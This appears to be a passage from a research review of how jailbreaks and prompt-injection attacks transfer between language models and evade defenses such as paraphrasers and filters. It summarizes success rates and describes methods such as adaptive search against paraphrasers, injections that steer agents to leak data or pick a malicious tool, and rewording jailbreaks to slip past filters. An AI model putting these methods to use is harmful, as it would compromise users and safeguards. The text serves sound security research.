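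In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against every type of defense it tested.

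### Expected success over paraphrases

A paraphraser can usually reword the same input in many ways, so a perturbation's robustness to rewording is an average. Let *x* be the perturbed input, *P*(*x*′ | *x*) the probability that the system rewords it as *x*′, and *s*(*x*′) the probability that the attack works on that rewording. The expected success is

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,s(x')\,]$$

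The excess version subtracts the same average for the request without the perturbation.

Suppose a paraphraser has three equally likely rewordings for each input. Perturbation A works 90% of the time without paraphrasing, but 0%, 3% and 6% of the time on its three rewordings, for an average of 3%. Perturbation B works only 60% of the time without paraphrasing, but 40%, 50% and 60% of the time on its rewordings, for an average of 50%. An attacker who ignores the paraphraser chooses A, so a test with that attacker makes the defense look excellent, even though an attacker who expects the paraphraser would choose B and succeed half the time.

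A perturbation's average success rate across rewordings depends on the paraphraser. A different model or instruction gives different rewordings, so the same perturbation can succeed often with one paraphraser and rarely with another. If the paraphraser always rewords the same input in the same way, the perturbation has to work after only one rewording.

A test that paraphrases each input once can estimate the average success rate over many inputs, but it can't distinguish a set of perturbations that each work 5% of the time from a set in which one in twenty always works and the rest never do. That difference matters if the attacker can try more than once.

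### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A paraphraser that cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 5% is much less useful against an attacker who can resubmit the same input and get a new rewording each time. At 5% per try, the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

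The tries aren't independent if some requests are harder than others. If half the requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have no chance, the average is still 5%, but 20 tries succeed on only 44% of requests. If one request in twenty always works and the rest never do, repetition adds nothing. It also adds nothing if the paraphraser and the target both give the same output every time. A system that suspends an account after a few suspicious messages limits the number of tries.

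When an attacker learns from failed attempts, the attempts are no longer independent, and later ones are more likely to succeed. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested injections collected from real web pages on AI agents that browse the web. The injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, when they were replayed unchanged. When a program could revise each injection up to 64 times using feedback from the agent, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

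Some of that increase could come from having more tries. If each try succeeded independently at the fixed rates, at least one of 64 identical tries would succeed 27% to 93% of the time, which is almost the same range. But an agent that ignores an injection once will probably ignore the same text on the same page again, so identical tries would likely do much worse. Replaying the original injections 64 times would show how much the revisions contributed.

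Voting over several paraphrases makes it less effective to submit the same attack repeatedly. Suppose the system rewords each input five times and returns a harmful answer only if at least three of the rewordings produce one. If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of producing one, a single submission succeeds about 0.12% of the time, and at least one of 20 submissions succeeds about 2% of the time. Voting gives little protection against a perturbation designed to survive the paraphraser, though, because it may work on most rewordings.

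### Perturbations designed for a paraphraser

Attackers can target the paraphraser itself. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, which found that paraphrasing removed nearly all of the effect of ordinary GCG suffixes, also tested this attack, using a Llama 2 chat model as the paraphraser. It reports an input, found with full access to the model's weights, that made the model return all ten tokens of an adversarial string unchanged. This shows that a paraphraser can reproduce a meaningless string exactly, but it doesn't measure how often the whole attack succeeds. The paper predicts that a paraphraser with hidden weights and instructions would be harder to attack, and leaves that case to future work.

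Their adaptive attack on retokenization was less successful. They tried strings that left the tokenizer little to break up, but with retokenization these worked no better on Vicuna than no string at all. This is only weak evidence that retokenization resists adaptive attacks, because the new strings worked only 7% of the time on Vicuna even without the defense.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks against the whole system, with a paraphraser placed in front of each of two agents. In the 100 test cases, an email, review or similar text contained a hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the harmful action, which avoids most of the difficulty of judging a reply.

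| Agent's model | Plain instruction, no defense | Paraphrased, with a string designed without the paraphraser | Paraphrased, with a string designed for the paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 8% | 54% |

Strings designed without the paraphraser succeeded no more often than a plain instruction with no string and no defense. Paraphrasing seems to have removed their effect and left the instruction, much as it did with GCG suffixes in chat models. Strings designed for the paraphraser raised success by 26 points on Vicuna and 46 on Llama3.

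This test favored the attackers, who knew the weights and instructions of both the agent and the paraphraser. The two also ran on the same model. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone, and combining the paraphraser with a filter for odd-looking text might have stopped some of these strings.

### Attacking a paraphraser through queries

The Gemini researchers tested paraphrasing against attackers who could query the system but didn't have its weights. They used another model to reword retrieved text before Gemini 2.0 received it, and tried three automated attacks. Actor-Critic and TAP use language models to revise a readable injection, while Beam Search adds random tokens to a readable injection. The table gives the success rates for stealing a passport number through a calendar entry.

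| Attack | No defense | Paraphrased, designed without the paraphraser | Paraphrased, designed with the paraphraser in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |

The middle column fits the distinction between token-level and meaning-level perturbations. All three attacks almost always succeeded without a defense, but after paraphrasing, the two readable ones kept much more of their success than Beam Search, which relied on random tokens. The 17.6% that remained for Beam Search may come from the readable part of its injections.

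With the paraphraser in place during the search, TAP recovered nearly all of its success, but the other two attacks got worse. The researchers suspect that some defenses give the search a poor signal without making the model safe. A paraphraser could do this by rewording each candidate differently, which makes real improvements hard to distinguish from random changes. Beam Search found its best injection after about 12,500 queries with the paraphraser and about 100,000 without it, which suggests that the adaptive search stalled early.

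Testing only with an adaptive attack can therefore also understate a weakness. An attacker can prepare both adaptive and fixed injections and use whichever work better, so the relevant rates are 95.2%, 53.0% and 17.6%. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of 24 comparisons across all eight defenses.

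Each rate is for a single injection tried once in each of 500 new conversations. The rates are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the injection that did best on those same conversations. The attacker makes all the queries in advance, about 1,080 for TAP, so limiting how often one user can resubmit a message wouldn't help against this kind of attack.

In these results, the attacker can query the hidden paraphraser. An attacker without that access would have to develop the perturbation on a substitute paraphraser, and the perturbation would then have to survive rewording by a different one.

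### Rewording the user's question

A retrieval system can also reword the question and leave the documents unchanged. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied injections that carry a short string optimized to make a search system retrieve them for a particular question. They measured the share of questions for which the planted text ranked among the top five results. They also had a small language model reword each question in five ways and averaged the results.

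Paraphrasing the question usually lowered the attack's retrieval rate by less than 10%, and the rate stayed above 90% on eight of 11 document collections. The main exception was a collection about COVID-19, where it fell to about 44%. The study also lists MS MARCO, a large set of web passages, as an exception, but its rate fell only from 69.8% to 67.9%.

In these tests the paraphraser rewords the question but never the optimized string. In the example the researchers print, most of the string's fragments are also words about the question's topic, so they still match the reworded question.

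When the attackers prepared for several paraphrases at once and tested on others, retrieval recovered on every collection. On MS MARCO it reached 79.1%, above the rate with no defense. Averaging over paraphrases may have pushed the search toward strings that match the question's meaning rather than a single phrasing. This test applies the expected-success definition, although the attackers probably drew both sets of paraphrases from the same model, which makes the test easier.

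In an experiment with a real company's archived emails, agents often turned a long question into a few search terms, even though they hadn't been told to reword questions as a defense. Strings prepared only for the original question still reached the top five search results in nearly every case. An older method, which puts the user's question in front of the injection, did so only 56% to 63% of the time in one of the tasks.

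A retrieved injection may still fail. In one task, GPT-4o retrieved the planted email every time but gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% to 16% of cases. The paraphrasing results from Chang and colleagues therefore show that rewording the question rarely prevents an injection from being retrieved, but they don't measure how often a reworded question leads to harm.

### Attackers who reword known jailbreaks

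Attackers can also paraphrase a jailbreak to hide it from a filter that would otherwise recognize it. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests its proposed defense against such paraphrases. The defense first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks, then checks the remaining prompts against summaries of published attack strategies. It separately checks the target model's replies.

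In one test, GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older model with weak safeguards, to make each prompt less similar to the known jailbreaks. Of the reworded prompts, 16.1% got past the similarity filter, 3.3% got past both input checks, and 1.4% jailbroke the model. Of the original prompts, 6.9% got past both input checks and 4.9% jailbroke the model.

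The success rate fell for two reasons. About half as many reworded prompts got past the input checks, even though more of them passed the similarity filter. Those that got through also worked less often, 20 out of 48 (42%) compared with about 71% of the originals. This lower rate among prompts that got through suggests a trade-off between escaping detection and keeping the jailbreak effective, since a synonym can remove the wording that made it work. But different prompts got through in the two cases, so the comparison isn't exact. Sending all the reworded prompts to the model with no defense would measure the loss directly.

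The defense's developers produced this result by testing one kind of rewording on one weak model. Their simulated attacker stopped as soon as a prompt passed the similarity filter, without testing whether it would pass the second check or still work. A real attacker could test for both and would keep the original wording whenever it worked better. The 1.4% is therefore closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

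Other evidence suggests that better search methods can reduce this trade-off. In *Baseline Defenses*, GCG could make its suffixes look more like ordinary text, but success soon fell below the rate for requests with no suffix. Two years later, Zhan and colleagues attacked agents that had a perplexity filter, using a search method designed to produce more natural strings. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 61% on the Llama3 agent, compared with 24% and 22% for ordinary GCG strings. The two studies used different tasks, but the more natural strings clearly could pass the filter without losing most of their effect.

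*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a much simpler filter, which blocks prompts containing stock jailbreak phrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded each of 60 attack prompts in five ways, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original trigger words. The filter blocked 10% of the original prompts but only 2% of the reworded ones. The rate fell from 20% to 5% for jailbreaks and from 25% to 0% for attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions, although the test included only eight original prompts of the latter kind.

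This fall is almost inevitable, since the paraphraser was instructed to avoid the words the filter looks for. Maiorano also put a real Gemini model behind the filter and found exactly the same block rates. But the test could have missed an effect of the model's safety training, because it counted only one stock refusal phrase and certain error codes as blocks. It would have counted a refusal in other words as a failure to block.

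In both studies, rewording helped attacks get past a filter that matches known wording. The results seem to conflict on whether rewording helps the attacker overall because Maiorano measured only blocking, while the GuardrailAgent test also measured whether the attack still worked. An attack's overall success rate is the chance that it passes the filter multiplied by the chance that it works once it has passed. Rewording raised the chance of passing from 80% to 95% for Maiorano's jailbreaks, so it would help the attacker overall only if the reworded prompts that passed worked at least 84% as often as the originals that passed. In the GuardrailAgent test, reworded prompts that passed worked about 59% as often as the originals that passed.

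## Tests on commercial models and AI agents

Most of the transfer experiments so far used open models, because researchers can keep those fixed and look inside them. Attackers usually care more about the systems that people pay for. A test on a commercial model can show whether an attack works on it on the day of the test. If the attack works and the same request fails without the perturbation, the main remaining doubt is whether the judge scored the responses correctly.

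Failures are harder to interpret. The company may filter inputs or outputs, add its own instructions before the conversation, or have recently changed the model. Suppose a perturbation makes a model comply 40% of the time, but an output filter catches 90% of the harmful replies, so the measured success rate is 4%. An unfiltered model would show the same rate if the perturbation made it comply only 4% of the time. The perturbation has transferred only in the first case, but an outsider can't tell the two cases apart. The measured rate therefore helps in judging how safe the product is, but it is nearly useless for deciding between theories of transfer.

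Success rates also go out of date when a company changes a filter without changing the model's name. OpenAI may have done this between the 2023 tests of GCG suffixes and Meade and colleagues' later check of those suffixes.

Most researchers access commercial models through an API and supply the system prompt and tools themselves. A study of "GPT-5 agents" therefore usually tests GPT-5 inside the researchers' own software, which could be easier or harder to attack than the company's app.

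### Optimized injections from a small open model

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested whether injections optimized on a small open model work on larger and commercial ones. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings in which an agent handles office files and email, bank payments, travel bookings or team messages. Each test pairs a harmless user task with a harmful attacker task, such as deleting a file. The attacker's text sits where outside text would normally appear, for example in the body of an email.

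When the agent has finished, a program checks the simulated setting and counts the attack as successful only if the file is gone, so no judge is needed. This test is also stricter than those in most jailbreak studies, because the attack fails if the agent agrees to the harmful task but calls the wrong tool.

The researchers adapted GCG to search for 15 tokens to put before a plainly worded instruction and 15 to put after it. They chose tokens to make the agent begin its response by saying it will carry out the instruction. They made one version for each task pair and a universal version from 18 training pairs. They ran each search four times and tried each resulting injection six times.

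The two versions worked 23.0% and 24.1% of the time over 80 task pairs on Qwen3-4B, the source model. The transfer test covered 20 pairs and included only searches that had produced a working injection on the source.

| Target | Made for one task pair | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
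| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | under 2% | under 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | under 2% | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

These rates count only the searches that succeeded on the source model. Over all 80 pairs, GCG injections from open models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time.

Size alone doesn't explain the drop. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source model, yet the injections still worked on it about a quarter of the time. They worked no more often on GPT-5-mini than on the larger GPT-5. The Qwen models share a developer, a tokenizer and presumably much of their training data, and the test can't separate the effects of these factors.

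On other models in the same family, the universal injections kept 47% to 76% of their success rate on the source model, while the other injections kept 35% to 40%. A string that has to work on many tasks can't depend much on the details of any one task, and it may also depend less on the quirks of the source model.

Every injection contains the instruction in plain words, which may explain some of the success within the Qwen family. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, but almost never in the other two settings. Hofer and colleagues give no such baseline for the larger Qwen models, so the excess success rates over the instruction alone are unknown for those models.

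GCG's gradients also seem to have contributed little. When the researchers proposed token swaps at random and kept the best ones, the attack worked on Qwen3-4B about 33% of the time in two of the four settings, compared with 25% for ordinary GCG. Swaps still had to lower the source model's loss, so an injection may need the two models' losses to agree in order to transfer. But gradient alignment seems to predict poorly which swaps a search will end up with.

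All of this comes from one source model. Hofer and colleagues note that searching on several models at once might improve transfer between families.

### How hard the commercial targets are

The same study also ran TAP, which searches for readable injections by querying the target throughout. The results therefore don't measure transfer, but they give a sense of how much any attack could achieve.

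TAP worked about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B and under 5% on GPT-5. Even readable injections made for GPT-5 usually failed, often because GPT-5 asked the user for more details instead of acting. A transferred injection that works 1% of the time on GPT-5 is therefore about four points behind the best attack in the study, but about 60 points behind the 61.3% success rate on the source model. TAP did better with repetition, as at least one of four attempts succeeded on 30% of task pairs with universal injections and on about 14% with pair-specific ones.

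The readable injections that worked on the two models also differed. On Qwen3-4B, TAP often succeeded straight away with injections that claimed the authority to override the user's task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims, and the injections that worked on it looked like a normal part of the document or the job. A readable injection developed against Qwen3-4B might therefore fail on GPT-5 as well. Hofer and colleagues did not test this, because they replayed only the GCG injections on other models.

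### Invented conversations and perturbed questions

Readable jailbreaks have reached much higher rates. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, May 2026) used a genetic-style search to write invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request, each sent as a single input. The source model was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and a judge scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (a detailed guide). The researchers then took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on the source model and sent them unchanged to five commercial models.

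| Target | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

The first column gives the headline rates. But all 40 conversations were selected because they had scored 5 on the source model, and by that standard only 17.5% transferred to GPT-5. The source model, gpt-oss-120B, also guided the search and judged the results. A search that keeps the highest scores will also keep conversations whose replies this judge overrates, and nobody checked the scores by hand.

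The source model refused all of the original requests. When the researchers sent it only the reworded requests from the end of the conversations, it gave replies scoring 4 or 5 to 48% of them. Much of the effect on the source model therefore came from rewording the request. Running the same baseline on GPT-5, with only the final messages, would show whether the invented conversation adds anything there.

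Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the low rates on Claude to Anthropic's safety training. That may be right, but their threat model allows for hidden filters and system prompts, and either could have caused the outright refusals that the two Claude models gave to about 25 of the 40 conversations.

The same kind of attack transferred very unevenly among open models. Conversations from gpt-oss-120B worked on three other models 46% to 72% of the time, while conversations from those models worked on gpt-oss-120B only 2%, 6% and 24% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's conversations worked 92% of the time on Qwen3-8B but 8% on gpt-oss-20B, so a readable attack can also fail almost completely on a second model.

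In *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, published in April 2026, Wang and Wang tried to get harmful content into a model's reasoning while leaving its final answer unchanged. They perturbed ordinary questions by adding harmful themes related to the topic and an instruction that appealed to authority. They then transferred the most successful perturbed questions between three commercial models. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and FreshQA asks about recent facts.

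| Source | Target | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | DeepSeek R1 | 91% | 72% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Qwen2.5-Max | 90% | 68% | 58% |
| o4-mini | Qwen2.5-Max | 87% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | o4-mini | 40% | 58% | 48% |

The rates of about 90% hold only for CommonsenseQA, and the criterion for success was lenient. GPT-4o only had to rate the reasoning above 1 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, and the answer had to stay the same.

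The source model also did little to shape these perturbations. A smaller model wrote them without querying the source, which mainly served to show which ones worked best. Attacks made directly on o4-mini succeeded on 86% of CommonsenseQA questions, but that is the best of three attempts. If the attempts were independent, a single attempt would succeed about 48% of the time, not far above the 40% for transferred perturbations. The same calculation gives 40% on StrategyQA and 35% on FreshQA, both below the transferred rates. Wang and Wang don't say how many attempts each transferred question had. If it was one, the transferred perturbations may have worked on o4-mini about as well as fresh ones.

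Two later studies tested jailbreaks from open source models on a wider range of targets. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (August 2026) reported success rates of 70% to 77% on GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 52.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. These are mostly the companies' small, cheap models, so the rates are weak evidence about the larger ones. The attack also transferred to diffusion language models, which the earlier suffix experiments did not include.

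*JailBound* (November 2026) made two sets of prompts using Qwen2.5-14B as the source model. Averaged over both sets, the prompts worked 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The set from the search's most aggressive optima worked less often than the other set on all three models, by about 8 to 19 percentage points. *JailBound* suggests that these prompts overfit the source model, as the 2023 suffixes may have done late in their search.

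Rankings of commercial models can change with the attack, so a claim that one company's model resists transfer better than another's needs evidence from more than one attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, from September 2026, tested two transferable attacks that rely on white-box access to a source model. On a single try, both worked on GPT-3.5 about 90% of the time. The first worked 4.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 11.9% on Claude Sonnet 4, while the second worked 11.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 1.7% on Claude Sonnet 4. With more tries, the first attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 44%, but the second's reached only 2%.

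### Triggers aimed at an agent's choice of tool

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested an attack that combines readable text with an optimized string. Agents often learn what a tool does from a description written by its supplier. In this attack, the attacker supplies a tool described as repairing damaged text or settling contradictions. In the pattern version, the attacker puts an optimized string inside a fake error message in material the agent reads. In the contradiction version, the string is part of the tool's description. The attack succeeds if the agent chooses the attacker's tool at the step where the error or contradiction appears.

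The researchers optimized strings on Qwen-2.5-7B and tested them in 52 cases from seven tasks. The last column shows the best rate that any of five older attacks reached on each target.

| Target | Pattern | Contradiction | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (source) | 75.0% | 78.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 67.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 61.5% | 42.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 32.7% | 3.9% |
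| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.2% | 25.0% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 59.6% | 25.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-3-Max | 84.6% | 15.4% | 26.9% |

Zhou and colleagues write that the pattern version also remains effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but their table of rates leaves out both models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were two years old at the time of the study.

These rates are high for an attack with an optimized string, but the string may not be the cause. The researchers also tested a similar disguised tool with an ordinary string. On Llama-3.1-8B it worked in 38 of the 52 cases (73%), more often than either optimized version carried over from Qwen. On Qwen-2.5-7B it worked in only 4. So the string clearly matters on its source model, while on Llama a plausible tool description seems to be enough. The comparison across commercial models doesn't include this control, so it can't show whether anything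 token-level transferred to them.

The setting also favored the attacker, because each agent had only two or three tools to choose from. In one of the seven tasks, a string optimized for an agent with three tools worked in four of six cases when the agent had four or five tools, in two when it had eight, and in none when it had twenty.

### Attacks written by people

The largest body of evidence on readable attacks comes from public red-teaming competitions, in which people attack AI systems for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents that ran on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. Attacks hidden in material the agent would read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants made as the agent's user.

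The organizers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per scenario made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the 44 scenarios. Ten attacks per scenario made most models break their rules in nearly all of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition. Attacks that had worked on robust models transferred best. Transfer was also high between models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

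*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a later competition that dealt only with indirect prompt injection. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, not reveal it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

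The organizers took up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and replayed them on the same 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

These rates include attacks replayed on the model they came from, which makes little difference for most models but matters for Opus. Its 2.5% rate is about 67 successes. Opus was the source of 44 of the attacks, and at least half of those worked on it again, so about a third or more of its successes weren't transfers.

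How well attacks transferred depended heavily on which model they had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus.

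Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The asymmetry in transfer could also arise without any particular shared weakness, simply because some attacks are stronger than others and some models are harder to break. Suppose ten attacks are rated from 1 to 10 for strength, and those rated 3 or higher break a weak model, while only those rated 9 or 10 break a strong one. Both attacks that break the strong model also break the weak one, so transfer from strong to weak is 100%. Only two of the eight attacks that break the weak model also break the strong one, so transfer from weak to strong is 25%.

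The scenarios may also affect transfer rates. Attacks succeeded against Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If those scenarios were easier to attack, the attacks that worked on Opus would succeed often on the other models for that reason alone. Comparing transfer rates within each scenario would remove this effect.

Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which makes successful attacks on different models more alike. One person wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Participants also knew the exact action they had to cause and could read the whole conversation before writing an injection. Real attackers rarely know that much, so the organizers treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

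The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents. Testing production agents should give a better idea of the risk to customers than testing a model inside researchers' software, though it will be harder to tell which part of the product stopped an attack.

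### Form, target or selection

GCG injections from Qwen3-4B worked on GPT-5 less than 2% of the time, while invented conversations from gpt-oss-120B worked on it 70% of the time. The conversations are readable and the GCG injections aren't, but most of the gap probably comes from the task and other differences between the studies. An injection has to make an agent abandon its user's task and call the right tool, while the invented conversations were jailbreaks, which only have to get a chat model to write a certain kind of text. TAP's injections were also readable, and the attacker could query GPT-5 while writing them, yet they worked less than 5% of the time.

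The next table gives the rates for one model from each of three companies, with the date of each study.

| Study | Source | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, May 2026 | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5: 70% | Gemini 3 Flash: 70% | Claude Opus 4.7: 17.5% |
| Hofer and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5: under 2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: up to 7.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: under 2% |
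| *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, August 2026 | An open model | GPT-5.4 Nano: 70–77% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 70–77% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 52.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4o: 51.9% | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 71.2% |
| *JailBound*, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5.1: 32.9% | Gemini 3 Pro: 47.5% | Claude Opus 4.5: 17.5% |

Success rates vary widely with the target model. The invented conversations had a 90% success rate on GPT-4o-mini and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A newer model isn't always a harder target. The competition's injections worked much less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro (16% against 45%), but *JailBound*'s prompts worked more often on the newer model (47.5% against 36.2%). None of these models was among those the three companies were selling as their best at the end of 2026.

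Selection raises the rates for readable attacks in particular. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues kept only conversations with the top score, Wang and Wang kept the best perturbed questions, and the competition organizers replayed only attacks that had succeeded. Hofer and colleagues selected more loosely, since a search could qualify with an injection that had worked only once in six tries on a small model. Real attackers also keep whatever works best, so selected rates are the right ones for judging risk, but they are misleading as evidence about the effect of an attack's form.

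In the second competition, people wrote all of the attacks in ordinary language and the organizers treated them alike, so it comes closest to holding the form of the attacks constant. Transfer still ranged from 0% to 81% depending on the source and the target. This range is as wide as the gap between readable and optimized attacks in different studies, so comparing those studies can't show how much readability contributes to transfer.

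Hofer and colleagues already have most of what they would need to compare readable and optimized injections fairly. They made both kinds on the same source model, for the same tasks, and checked success in the same way. If they replayed the readable ones on the same seven targets, with the same selection rule and the plain instruction as a baseline, the form of the attack would be almost the only difference.
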